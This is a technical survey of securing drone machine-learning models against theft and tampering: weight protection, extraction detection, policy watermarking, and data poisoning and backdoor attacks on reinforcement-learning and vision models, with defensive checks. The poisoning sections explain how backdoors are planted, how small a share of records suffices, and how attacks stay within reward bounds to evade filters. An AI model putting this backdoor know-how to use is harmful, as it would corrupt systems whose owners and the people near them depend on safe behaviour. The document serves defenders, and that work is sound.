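| Trusted execution | An isolated part of the processor, closed to other software, runs the model | Slower decisions | The model is too large, or the chip leaks physical signals |
| Key held off the aircraft | The operator loads the key before take-off, and it disappears when the power goes off | A restart leaves the drone without its model | The attacker gets the aircraft with the power still on |
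| Erasure on loss | The drone deletes its key when it detects a crash or capture | A false alarm disables the model | The crash damages the computer before it can delete a stored key |

These measures work best together. With secure boot, for example, the processor can release the decryption key only to signed software, so an attacker can't get the key by booting the computer with other software. The owner should also sign the model file, because the secure boot check would otherwise miss a policy on a separate memory card, such as the one that PX4's RAPTOR module reads.

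Deleting the key is much quicker than deleting the model, since an AES key is at most 32 bytes long and the encrypted file is useless without it. Deciding when to delete the key is harder. If a drone treats a lost radio link as a sign of capture and deletes the key, anyone with a jammer can switch off its perception, so it must be able to land safely without the model. If the key is kept off the aircraft, loading it by cable before take-off is safer than sending it over the radio link, because MAVLink doesn't encrypt messages by default.

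#### What trusted execution costs

Of the measures in the table, only trusted execution shields the weights from other software while the model runs. But it is slow, and it often has too little memory for a large model. Suppose that an image normally takes time T to process, that a share f of the work moves into the trusted part, and that this work runs s times slower there. If moving data between the two parts takes time c, each image takes

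$$t = T\,(1 - f + s f) + c$$

The detector that Scaleout tested takes 30 milliseconds per image. If protection made computation ten times slower, a hypothetical figure, protecting the whole model would raise that time to 300 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would then travel 6 metres per image instead of 0.6. Protecting only a tenth of the work would take 57 milliseconds plus c, in which time the drone would travel at least 1.1 metres.

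Several systems therefore protect only some layers and run the rest on the graphics processor. One of them, ShadowNet, disguises the weights it sends outside the trusted part. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results, but they needed five manual steps to prepare each model, and the prototype's developers had tested it on only one type of development board. Data passing between the two parts can also reveal information about the protected layers.

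Another problem is that training changes many layers, so if the owner splits the network afterwards, some of what they wanted to hide may end up in the exposed part. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the split before training. All the private knowledge goes into small added slices, which run in the trusted part, while a public network runs outside it. The paper reports full protection of the model with computation reduced by a factor of ten. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) tested the same approach against attackers who knew which public network the owner had started from. Attackers who tried to tell whether a particular example was in the training data did no better than guessing.

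The landing-pad classifier shows why the order matters. Ahmari and colleagues added layers with about half a million parameters, or 2 megabytes, which is little to protect. But they also adjusted the last four layers of the public network, and those adjustments would be exposed if only the added layers ran in the trusted part. An owner who planned for protection would leave the public layers unchanged, though this might reduce accuracy.

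Trusted execution protects a model from other software, but someone with a probe could still measure electromagnetic leakage of the kind Horvath and colleagues recorded.

### Limiting what queries reveal

Someone who can't access the weights can still query the model and train a copy on its outputs. The simplest countermeasure is to make those outputs less detailed, such as by giving a landing decision without a confidence score. On a drone, this works only for outputs that leave the aircraft, for example through an app or a shared log, because the planner needs the full output.

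Owners who must share scores can alter them. Prediction Poisoning changes the scores slightly, so that a network training on them adjusts its weights in the wrong direction. According to Nayan and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of copies by up to 65% and that of the original by 1% to 2%. Adaptive Misinformation gives wrong answers to inputs that don't resemble the training data, because attackers often use such inputs. It lowered a copy's accuracy to 14.3%. These results come from image classifiers that were not on drones. When Nayan and colleagues ran both methods on a small network, the energy used rose from less than 1 joule to about 30, whereas AES encryption on a larger network used about 3. *FlowGuard* (2026), on protecting models in energy systems, adds that altering the scores doesn't stop an attacker who copies a model from its decisions alone.

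Adaptive Misinformation could be dangerous in flight, because legitimate inputs can also look unfamiliar. A person lying on a landing pad might not resemble anything in the training images, and the drone would then get a deliberately wrong answer when accuracy mattered most. Owners should apply such methods only to the outputs they share and never to those the planner uses.

#### Detecting unusual queries

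PRADA, a detector from 2018, measures the distance between each new query and the client's earlier ones. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but in some attacks that use artificial inputs they do not. PRADA raises an alarm when a standard statistical test (Shapiro-Wilk) shows that the distances depart too far from this pattern.

*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested the PRADA detector against an attacker who made 2,500 queries to a classifier of handwritten digits. Recall is the share of attack queries that the detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

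| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One client makes all the queries | 46.2% | 100% |
| Many clients share the queries, and PRADA checks each client separately | 0% | Not reported |
| Many clients share the queries, and PRADA checks them together | 83.1% | 100% |
| PRADA checks them together, but the attacker adds many ordinary queries | 99.3% | 1.0% |

In the second test, no client made enough queries for the statistical check to begin. In the last test, PRADA no longer distinguished attack queries from harmless ones, despite its high recall. About 99% of the traffic was harmless, and a detector that flagged every query would have had about the same precision and recall.

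Later detectors address some of these weaknesses. FDINet monitors activity inside the model to find clients that work together, although *FlowGuard* notes that it still needs enough queries from each identity. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that PRADA and a later method, SEAT, are good at catching large numbers of structured queries but may miss attackers who imitate ordinary use. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that some detectors require owners to retrain models already in service together with the detector. For a drone, this would also mean testing the flight model again.

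A drone's camera produces long runs of nearly identical images, which might set off a detector designed for the more varied queries sent to an online service. If the drone has been captured, no owner is nearby to respond to the alarm. Query detection is most useful when the model stays on a server that many drones or customers share.

Query detection does not help against someone who only watches the drone fly, because the observer sends no queries and the drone processes the same images whether or not anyone is watching. An observer who provokes reactions is easier to notice. In the experiments of Li, He and colleagues, for example, a robot posed as an obstacle and repeatedly approached another robot. An operator could look for this pattern in a drone's flight logs.

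### Making flight less revealing

Against a passive observer, the owner can only change how the drone behaves. Behzadan and Hsu proposed choosing at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one. If Q(s, a) is the return the policy expects after taking action a in state s, the permitted actions are those for which

$$\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) \le \Omega$$

where Ω is the largest loss that the owner will accept at one step. The algorithm printed in their paper has the inequality the wrong way round, which would permit the bad actions instead. They did not test the idea.

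Small losses add up over a flight. With a discount γ and accurate Q-values, the total loss can reach Ω / (1 − γ), which is 100Ω when γ is 0.99. With the reward function of Eschmann and colleagues, where steady hovering approaches a return of 150, an owner willing to lose 10% of that return could allow a loss of only 0.15 per step.

Other researchers measure unpredictability by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

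where $p_i$ is the probability that the drone takes path i. A drone that chooses equally among four routes has an entropy of 2 bits, and an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which route it took. If buildings and no-fly zones leave only one route, the entropy is zero. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) found the same pattern in simulated tasks: the more a task restricted an agent's paths, the fewer observations were needed to predict them. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019), in *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability*, designed controllers that make entropy as high as possible while guaranteeing a set level of expected reward, and tried them on numerical examples of motion planning.

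But a policy that is hard to predict can still be easy to copy. A copy that also chose equally among the four routes would reproduce the policy perfectly. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) therefore tries to hide the policy's probabilities by choosing policies whose individual moves reveal little about them. An observer can still compensate by watching longer. If a drone turns left at a certain point half the time, an observer who watches n flights can estimate that probability with a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points after 100 flights.

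Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, trained policies to mislead anyone who copies them. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, they trained two policies together to reach one corner. The agent picks one at random for each journey and follows it to the end. An observer who doesn't know which policy is active learns a mixture of the two. The copy switches between them from step to step, and many of its moves cancel out.

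The best possible policy took 9 steps on average, the protected pair took 16.24, and the observer's copy took 44.27 despite being trained on a million recorded steps. When the observer copied an ordinary pair of policies that was about as slow as the protected one, the copy performed as well as the original, so the protection came from the joint training rather than the slower routes. But the protected pair took 80% longer than the best policy, which would turn a 10-minute drone flight into an 18-minute one.

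The protection also depends on the observer treating each moment separately. An observer who considers the whole journey may be able to work out which policy is active. In preliminary tests against such an observer, Zhan and colleagues found little difference in performance between the protected policies and the copy. They also say that nobody should deploy an unpredictable robot among people. An owner who wants some randomness can choose at random among safe routes and departure times, and keep landing and avoidance manoeuvres predictable.

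### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. To do so, the owner can add a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the model or its behaviour. Early watermarks for policies were secret responses to particular situations. To check for one, the owner had to put the suspect policy in the relevant situation or read its internal state. Copies could also lose the watermark, as Chen and colleagues found in Cart-Pole.

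Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, designed a watermark that an owner can detect from outside. Many policies calculate an average action and add random noise to it. The method replaces this noise with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a certain range of frequencies. At any single moment, the actions have the same probabilities as before. The owner later regenerates the secret noise and checks how closely the robot's movements follow it at those frequencies. The measure of agreement, called coherency, runs from 0 to 1. Under simplified assumptions about the robot's physics, it satisfies

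$$|C|^2 = \frac{R}{R+1}$$

where R is the strength of the watermark in the recorded motion divided by the strength of everything else. If the two are equally strong, C is about 0.71. If the watermark is a tenth as strong as the rest, C is about 0.30.

Amir and colleagues tested this on a real wheeled robot with motion-capture cameras, and on simulated robots with rendered video. Recordings of about 1,000 decisions, or 25 to 50 seconds, were enough for near-perfect detection in most tests. The robots earned about the same reward as before. The cameras were stationary and had a clear view throughout, which would be harder to arrange for a drone. The method also needs a policy that acts partly at random, so it would not work on one that always gives the same command in the same state.

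#### How the statistical test works

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide the watermark earlier in the calculation. Their robot policies turn a list of random numbers, called a seed, into a sequence of movements. For some sequences, the owner mixes the ordinary seed z with a secret one, r:

$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\; z + \beta\, r$$

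Here β sets the strength of the watermark. The mixed seed has the same distribution as an ordinary one, so it looks like normal noise to anyone without the key.

To test a suspect robot, the owner records its commands, estimates which seeds would have produced them, and calculates a score s for how well these match the secret seeds. The owner then repeats the calculation with 32 decoy keys, which shows what scores wrong keys produce. With m and σ for the average and spread of the decoy scores, the result for one run is

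$$Z = \frac{s - m}{\sigma}$$

The owner adds up Z over several runs and claims a match if the total is higher than 99% of the totals from decoy keys. In the single-arm simulator, one run with the weaker of the two models gave only moderate evidence. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the owner would detect that watermark about 30% of the time from one run, 90% from four and almost always from 16. With 16 runs, they detected the watermark every time in all four combinations of model and simulator. They could also tell which of 33 keys a robot carried, so an owner who gave each customer a different key could trace a leak.

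A 1% rate of false matches is too high to justify accusing a competitor. An owner who tested 100 innocent companies would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. In one of the four combinations, the actual rate on unmarked robots was 2.4%. Liu and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold could still detect the real watermark while letting only about one in a million wrong keys pass, but this figure comes from a fitted curve rather than direct measurement.

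#### How copies lose the watermark

The two teams disagree about how easily an attacker can filter out a watermark. Amir and colleagues argue that a filter would also remove movements the robot needs. Liu and colleagues added a simple repeating signal directly to a robot's commands and found that a filter reduced the signal's detection score by about 90% while changing the commands only modestly. They didn't test the less regular noise Amir and colleagues use, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Liu and colleagues' own watermark survived most changes to the commands, but with one model the strongest smoothing and added noise reduced detection to below 20%, even over 64 runs, without making the robot much worse at its task.

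Imitation is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues trained new policies on the watermarked robots' behaviour and tested them for the watermark. Detection scored 0.504 and 0.508, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new policies had learned how the robots usually responded to a scene but drew their own random numbers. A more repetitive watermark survived better, with scores of 0.74 to 0.87, but it was less well hidden and allowed far fewer keys. Amir and colleagues expect that imitation could also remove their watermark, but they didn't test this.

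These watermarks can therefore show that someone is running the owner's original software, but not that someone has trained a copy from recorded flights. A thief who extracted the weights could also run them with an ordinary random-number generator. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the weights and the generator stay sealed, but an owner can't assume that after a drone is captured.

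An owner can also look for a fingerprint, which is distinctive behaviour that nobody planted, such as the model's unusual mistakes. A high-fidelity copy repeats many of these mistakes. But models that two companies build from the same public network may also share mistakes, so the owner needs to compare the suspect model with several independently trained ones before concluding that it was copied.

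### Recordings that are hard to learn from

Some owners want to publish recordings that others can use to test models but not to train them. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) describes MUTE, a method that adds faint patterns to the images in robot demonstrations. The patterns encode the robot's next action. A model trained on these images learns to predict actions from the patterns instead of the scene, and fails when the patterns are absent. The patterns barely affect models that are already trained, so their test scores change very little.

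| Test | Success after training on clean images | Success after training on protected images |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, three simulated task sets | 74% to 85% | 0% to 7% |
| RoboTwin, simulated two-armed robots | 78.4% | 17.0% |
| Meta-World, simulated tasks | 62.6% | 33.4% |
| Real two-armed robot, passing a cup | 90% | 0% |
| Real two-armed robot, washing a dish | 60% | 0% |

The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could vary. Simple image processing before training partly removed the protection and raised success on one task set from 7% to as much as 30.4%.

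MUTE protects published data, not a deployed model. An attacker can still get clean images by filming a drone, or capture the drone and feed its model other images. MUTE also leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged, so it would not stop someone from using flight logs to copy a policy that takes position and speed as inputs. Owners who use the method are poisoning their own data. The study warns that developers who unknowingly train on protected recordings may deploy unreliable robots, and recommends that owners label these recordings.

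### Planning for the loss of an aircraft

A fleet that makes 200 flights a day and loses one drone in every 2,000 flights loses a drone every ten days on average. If testing a new model takes a month, the owner can't replace the model after each loss and should assume that someone may already have the current one.

Information is easiest to protect when it isn't on board. Maps and target lists, which investigators reportedly read from the Molniya's computer, don't need to be part of a model or remain in storage between flights, so the operator can load only the map that a flight requires. Training data is harder to separate from the model, since an attacker can infer from a model whether it was trained on a particular example. If images of a site are sensitive, the owner should consider leaving them out of the training set.

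After a capture, replacing the model makes the old one less useful to the attacker only if the new model behaves differently. Retraining in the same way on the same data may reproduce many of the same weaknesses. In both the Pong and the FlyTrap experiments, misleading inputs tended to work less well on a different kind of model, so the owner should change the architecture or the training method. The owner can prepare and test the replacement in advance. Using different models in different parts of the fleet would also limit the damage from one capture, but each model would need its own tests.

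Safety should not depend on keeping the model secret. Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that an enemy knows everything except the key, and a drone's owner can similarly give testers the complete model. Safeguards that do not depend on the model still work after it leaks. For example, a stolen copy of the insulator detector would not help anyone change the inspection drone's safety region around the tower.

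## Checking training data, rewards and supplied models for poisoning

Keeping a model secret doesn't help if someone corrupted it before its first flight. Suppose a supplier tampers with the images used to train a landing-pad classifier. If the supplier swaps labels at random, test accuracy falls across the board, so the owner will probably notice. If the supplier labels every wet pad as unsafe, the error is targeted. The drone won't land after rain, and testing will reveal this only if the test images include wet pads. If the supplier plants a backdoor, which makes the classifier misread images containing a chosen trigger, the owner's tests will probably miss it because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger.

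An attacker's target depends on how the model learns: the images or their labels in supervised learning, the expert's recorded actions in imitation learning, and the rewards, recorded states or simulator in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Passerone add that attackers can delete records as well as insert or change them, and can do so by intercepting data during collection. Deletion is hard to spot because the remaining records can all be true. If an attacker removed every flight in which continuing towards an obstacle ended badly, a policy trained on the rest would continue towards obstacles too often. Pretrained weights and training software can also introduce bad behaviour, even when the training data are clean.

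### How altered rewards change a decision

A small example shows how many records an attacker has to alter. A drone approaching an obstacle can brake or continue, and its policy learns from recorded flights which action earns the higher average reward. Braking truly earns 1.0 and continuing 0.2. The attacker changes the reward to 5 in a share p of the "continue" records, so their average becomes

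$$(1-p)\times 0.2 + p\times 5 = 0.2 + 4.8p$$

Continuing looks better than braking once this average exceeds 1.0, which happens when p is greater than 0.8/4.8, or one sixth.

The owner can prevent this by clipping rewards, which here means replacing any reward above 1 with 1. The average is then 0.2 + 0.8p, which stays below 1.0 unless the attacker alters every "continue" record. But the attacker can also lower the rewards for braking. If rewards may range from −1 to 1, and the attacker changes the same share p of the "brake" records to −1, the average for braking falls to 1 − 2p. Continuing then looks better when

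$$0.2 + 0.8p > 1 - 2p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{2}{7}$$

Clipping has raised the attacker's cost from about 17% of one kind of record to about 29% of both kinds.

Clipping rewards can also remove safety information. If an owner clipped the rewards of Eschmann and colleagues at −1, leaving the permitted range, which normally carries a penalty of 100, would score no worse at that step than hovering 2.5 metres from the target. But if the owner allowed large penalties, an attacker could write −100 into "brake" records, and in the example would need to alter fewer than 1% of them.

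Recalculating the rewards is a better check where possible. The reward in that study is a formula, so an owner can recalculate it from the recorded states and motor commands and investigate any record where the result differs from the stored reward. This fails if the attacker also changed the states, or if the reward was a person's rating.

### Why a backdoor needs so few records

Suppose the training set has a million records, half of them "continue" records. To change the drone's decision in general, the attacker in the first example must alter 83,334 of them. If a trigger appears in only 600 of the "continue" records, a policy that can recognise it learns separately which action has the higher reward in those states, so altering 101 records is enough to change the decision when the trigger is present. Those changes affect about 0.01% of the data and raise the average reward for continuing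 across the whole set by less than 0.001.

An attacker who inserts the triggered records can also alter all of them. Clipping rewards then doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can assign the highest permitted reward to continuing and the lowest to braking whenever the trigger is present.

Real networks generalise across situations rather than keeping a separate average for each one. A network may therefore ignore a few odd records, or may apply what it learned from them to scenes that only resemble the trigger. The number of records an attacker needs in practice has to be found by experiment.

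### What the drone studies found

The landing-pad study by Ahmari and colleagues is the clearest drone example. The researchers trained a classifier on 60% of their 5,000 or more images, after adding a small pattern to 30% of the training images (roughly 900) and mislabeling them. The classifier was right on 96.4% of clean test images and 73.3% of images with the pattern.

The drop of 23 percentage points shows that the pattern affected the classifier, but it does not measure how well the backdoor worked. Some of the triggered images may already have belonged to the attacker's target class, so assigning them to that class would count as correct. If half of them did, and the classifier got all of those right, the attack succeeded on 53% of the others. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which concerns ordinary image classifiers, avoids this problem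 by adding the trigger only to test images from other classes.

That study also trains each model on clean data first, for comparison. Ahmari and colleagues report no such baseline. Without one, we can't tell how much the poisoning reduced accuracy on clean images, or whether the pattern would also have confused a classifier trained on clean data. If it would have, part of the accuracy drop on images with the pattern would be an ordinary input effect rather than a backdoor.

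According to the abstract, the researchers used DroNet, a navigation network, but the text describes training VGG16. They took the images from videos, where neighbouring frames look almost the same, and don't say whether frames from the same flight appear in both the training and test sets. The abstract also mentions a framework for identifying infected models, but the paper gives no detection results. The researchers never used the classifier to land an aircraft. A real landing system might combine results from many frames or check the pad with another sensor, so a 27% error rate on single images doesn't mean that 27% of landings would fail.

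Mynuddin and colleagues (2024) studied both attack and defence in drone navigation. Ahmari and colleagues write that this work used custom datasets to reveal Trojan behaviour, and that real-time use on aircraft with limited computing power needs further adaptation. Mynuddin also took part in the landing study, so the navigation and landing studies are not independent evidence.

### From video games to a wheeled robot

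Most research on poisoned policies has used Atari video games. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted the first backdoors of this kind by altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. Two kinds of attacker could plant one. A company hired to train the policy can change the policy's actions during training, as well as the states and rewards. A supplier of the training environment can change only the states and rewards. The altered rewards stayed within the normal range of −1 to 1, so clipping rewards to that range would not have stopped the attacks.

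*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the share to 0.003% of training steps by choosing the moments when the attacker's action would do the most harm. The attacker needs a simulator of the victim's task to find those moments. These percentages are small partly because the training sets are very large. The 20,000 states in the first study are about 22 times as many records as were altered in the landing study.

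A fixed reward for the attacker's chosen action doesn't always make the policy learn it. With the reward function of Eschmann and colleagues, a steadily hovering drone can have an expected further return of about 150, so a single bonus of 1.5 would not make up for an action that loses it. *SleeperNets*, a 2024 paper by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, proved that fixed changes to rewards can fail in this way. Their attacker waits until an episode is over and then adjusts rewards to offset what the policy would have received later. They altered less than 0.05% of the data and tested the attack in six environments, including simulated robot navigation and driving.

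This helps the defender, because large future returns require large adjustments. Cancelling the hovering drone's return would take a reward of about −150, while the reward function gives at most 1.5 and rarely goes much below −100. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested TrojDRL and SleeperNets on an Atari game whose rewards normally run from 0 to 1. Both attacks produced obvious spikes outside that range, and both became much less effective when the researchers enforced it. The study's own attack stayed within the range and still succeeded. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports nearly 100% attack success in 12 Atari games with rewards adjusted to look consistent over time. Enforcing bounds on rewards is worthwhile because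 it takes little effort, but an owner can't rely on them.

#### The TurtleBot3 tests

An attack's high success rate in a game doesn't carry over directly to a physical robot. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained poisoned policies in a simulator with PPO and TRPO, two common training algorithms. They then ran the policies on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR. Each attack altered 5% of the training steps, and the trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

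| Attack | Reached the goal with no trigger (PPO) | Attack success (PPO) | Attack success (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | | |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| New attack by Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |

The older attacks did badly even though they poisoned a far larger share of the data than in their original tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the LiDAR. A patch changes the camera image but not the LiDAR readings, which differ on every approach, so the policy never receives quite the same input twice. Their own attack trained the policy on patches that varied in appearance, and its success rate fell to 43.4% when they used a single fixed patch.

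This suggests that a sensor the attacker can't influence makes simple backdoors on a drone less reliable but doesn't remove them. The robot also moved slowly across a flat indoor floor, whereas a drone would see the patch at higher speed and from changing heights and angles.

The study's result applies to an attacker who controls the training code, such as a contractor. The study wrongly describes the attacker as able to alter only a small part of the training data. The published algorithm also adds a separate training step that pushes the policy towards the attacker's action, which a data supplier could not do.

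Raising the altered share of the data to 15% increased attack success to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the trigger. An owner who knew how well an unpoisoned policy could perform might notice that loss of nearly ten percentage points, but could easily mistake the two-point loss in the main test for chance.

### Triggers made of movement

A trigger can be a movement rather than an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other vehicles, such as two cars overtaking the victim at the same time. They worked in a driving simulator and assumed that the attacker was an outside data-labelling company with access to the whole dataset but not to the training process. Developers of self-driving cars commonly hire such companies. The attacker altered 10%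 of the data so that the car would swerve left or brake suddenly when other vehicles performed the manoeuvre.

On the easiest route, a car trained without poisoning completed every trip. The poisoned car also completed every trip in ordinary traffic, but it failed every trip on which the two cars overtook together. Across three manoeuvres and three levels of difficulty, the poisoned cars failed 56% to 100% of trips when the trigger occurred.

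Altered demonstrations had more mixed effects. One car learned by plain imitation, so only the changed actions affected it, not the changed rewards. It failed 90% of easy trips with the trigger and 33% without. On the hardest route, the trigger made it stray nearly 12 times as far from the path of a car trained without poisoning, but it failed no more often (31% of trips with the trigger and 35% without). The imitating car drove poorly to begin with, so this is weak evidence that imitation learning is safer.

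Chen and colleagues also made these backdoors precise by adding examples in which the victim drove correctly during manoeuvres that resembled the trigger, such as one car overtaking. With these examples, poisoned cars failed at most 13% of trips when they met such manoeuvres, compared with 78% to 100% without them. A tester who staged a scene similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, would therefore probably see normal driving.

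Of the two defences tried during training, smoothing the recorded paths reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target action was braking, but not at all when it was swerving. The other, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the network and adds random noise. It prevented no failures, probably because the altered records didn't produce unusually large changes.

No one has shown this attack on a drone, and the simulator gave the car ready-made descriptions of its surroundings, which a real vehicle would have to extract from its sensors. The attack still matters for checking drone data because the trigger is a sequence of frames that can each look normal, so reviewing single images would not reveal it.

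### When the training data are clean

A model can be compromised even if the owner's stored data is untouched. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025; AAAI conference proceedings, 2026) demonstrates two such attacks, both tested on six Atari games.

The first attack hides in the software that stores a policy's recent experience during training. This component looks routine, and developers seldom read its code. The compromised version alters the experience the policy learns from, so every policy trained with it acquires the backdoor. The poisoned policies took the attacker's chosen action in 23% to 100% of triggered states, depending on the game.

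Vyas and colleagues say that this backdoor survives full retraining, but they argue this from how the attack works and don't report a retraining test. The claim also depends on the owner using the same training software again, since a clean copy would not reintroduce the backdoor. An owner who finds a poisoned policy should therefore replace the training software before retraining.

The second attack edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no training data. It produced the attacker's action in more than 99% of triggered states in every game, while the policies kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance. On ordinary inputs, the edited policy behaves like the original with a few units removed. Networks usually tolerate such a loss, so an acceptance test on ordinary inputs can miss the edit. The attack also evaded two published methods for cleaning finished policies.

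Vyas and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload the edited policy to a public repository under a name similar to the original's. Drone developers face the same risk when they download a pretrained flight policy or vision network.

A simulator can also carry a backdoor. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) points out that many robotics simulators only receive actions and return the robot's next state, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. Its attack slightly changes the simulated physics without seeing or altering the rewards. The study reports the first backdoors to transfer from a simulator to real robot hardware. Recalculating the rewards would not reveal this attack, because they would all be correct for the states the simulator returned. The owner could instead replay recorded flights in the simulator and compare the motion, but this would miss a change that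 occurs only in situations absent from the recordings.

### The available checks

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on this subject. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led its development with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers AI in general rather than drones specifically. The table combines its advice with what the experiments above imply.

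| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Who supplied or changed each record, and whether any are missing | Bad data from an approved supplier |
| Signed data and weights | Changes made after signing | Anything already wrong at signing |
| Independent relabelling | Wrong labels | Altered images with correct labels, and false rewards |
| Recalculating rewards | Rewards that don't match the recorded states | False states or a dishonest simulator |
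| Outlier tests | Unusual records | Poisoned records within the normal range |
| Influence tests | Records that contribute to a known error | Errors that nobody has seen yet |
| Trusted reference set | General degradation and some targeted errors | Behaviour in situations that the set doesn't contain |

#### Provenance and signatures

NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger that records where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. Whoever changes the data signs the new version, and even a permanently cropped or flipped image gets its own entry. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the owner stops the run and audits the whole database. The ledger is the best protection against deletion because a missing flight leaves a gap in the records, even when the remaining data looks normal.

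A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether the file has changed. This is useful for large image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of those addresses expire, and anyone who buys one can replace the images it leads to. The NSA says an attacker could often buy enough of a collection to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the list's publisher includes a hash for each image, anyone downloading the images can discard those that no longer match.

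A signature shows who approved the data and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not show whether the data were correct. The malicious labelling company in the driving study could have signed all its false records. If a stranger puts an object on a landing pad before the survey flight, a signed photograph will show the altered pad.

The NSA advises buyers to ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their models contain no known compromised data, but this doesn't cover compromises the supplier hasn't found, which include most backdoors. A signature on a downloaded policy helps only if the owner checks that it belongs to the original developer, since someone who uploaded a look-alike could sign it too. Owners who convert a model before loading it onto the drone should also sign the converted file. Owners should record the exact versions of the simulator and training software used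 for each model, so they can tell which models to retrain if a supplier later reports a compromised version.

#### Relabelling

Asking other people to label the images again is practical for datasets as small as the one in the landing study. At ten seconds per image, one person could relabel 3,000 training images in a little over eight hours. If three people each make independent mistakes on 5% of images, a majority vote on a yes-or-no label is wrong about 0.7% of the time:

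$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007$$

The calculation assumes honest mistakes. If one company employs two of the three people, it can decide every label. The people should also work without seeing the original labels, which might influence them.

Relabelling would have exposed the attack in the landing study, because the altered images had wrong labels. It would also suit the attacks in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), in which the attacker changes only the labels. It fails against clean-label attacks, where the attacker subtly changes the images but each label is correct. The NSA warns that human reviewers may accept such edits as valid even though they affect what a machine learns.

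#### Random inspection and outlier tests

Looking through a random sample of the data works only when the attacker has altered a lot of it. If a share f of the records is bad, a sample of n records contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

The table applies this to the experiments, giving the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one altered record. The inspector would still have to recognise that the record had been altered.

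| Study | Setting | Share altered | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmari and colleagues | Photographs taken from an aircraft | 30% | 9 |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Driving simulator | 10% | 29 |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulator training, real wheeled robot | 5% | 59 |
| Rathbun and colleagues | Games and simulators | Under 0.05% | At least 6,000 |
| Kiourti and colleagues | Video games | 0.025% | 12,000 |
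| Cui and colleagues | Games and other standard tasks | 0.003% | 100,000 |

Someone inspecting the training images for a morning would very likely have found the landing study's attack, which altered 30% of them. It is unknown whether a few dozen altered images would have produced the same backdoor, and the answer matters more to an owner than the result at 30%.

Software can examine every record, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose an outlier test caught all 20,000 altered states in the first Atari study and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 80 million. Only 2.4% of its roughly 820,000 alarms would be correct. Deleting every flagged record might be tolerable for a game, but the unusual records in drone data include emergency manoeuvres and people lying on landing pads, and losing those examples would harm the model most. The owner should review such records before removing them.

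Attackers can also design their data to look ordinary, as in the attacks with in-range rewards. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work on stronger poisoning attacks that, according to its title, "break data sanitization defenses". NSA recommends outlier tests and filtering before every training run, but says that filtering data for large general-purpose models is a best-effort endeavour and that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it.

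NSA also suggests adding more clean data, so that good examples outnumber bad ones. This counters general degradation. In the braking example, doubling the number of unaltered "continue" records would roughly halve the effect of the altered ones. Adding clean data does much less against a backdoor, because the new records don't contain the trigger and so don't contradict what the policy learned about it.

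#### Influence tests

When a model makes a known mistake, an influence test looks for the training records responsible. In its simplest form, the owner removes record i, trains again, and compares the error on the problem case $x^*$, whose correct answer is $y^*$:

$$I_i = \ell\big(f_{\theta_{-i}}(x^*),\, y^*\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x^*),\, y^*\big)$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters learned without record i. A strongly negative value means that the model does better without the record, which makes the record suspicious. Calculating this value for each of 3,000 images would take 3,000 training runs, or about four months at an hour each, so researchers usually estimate it from the network's gradients.

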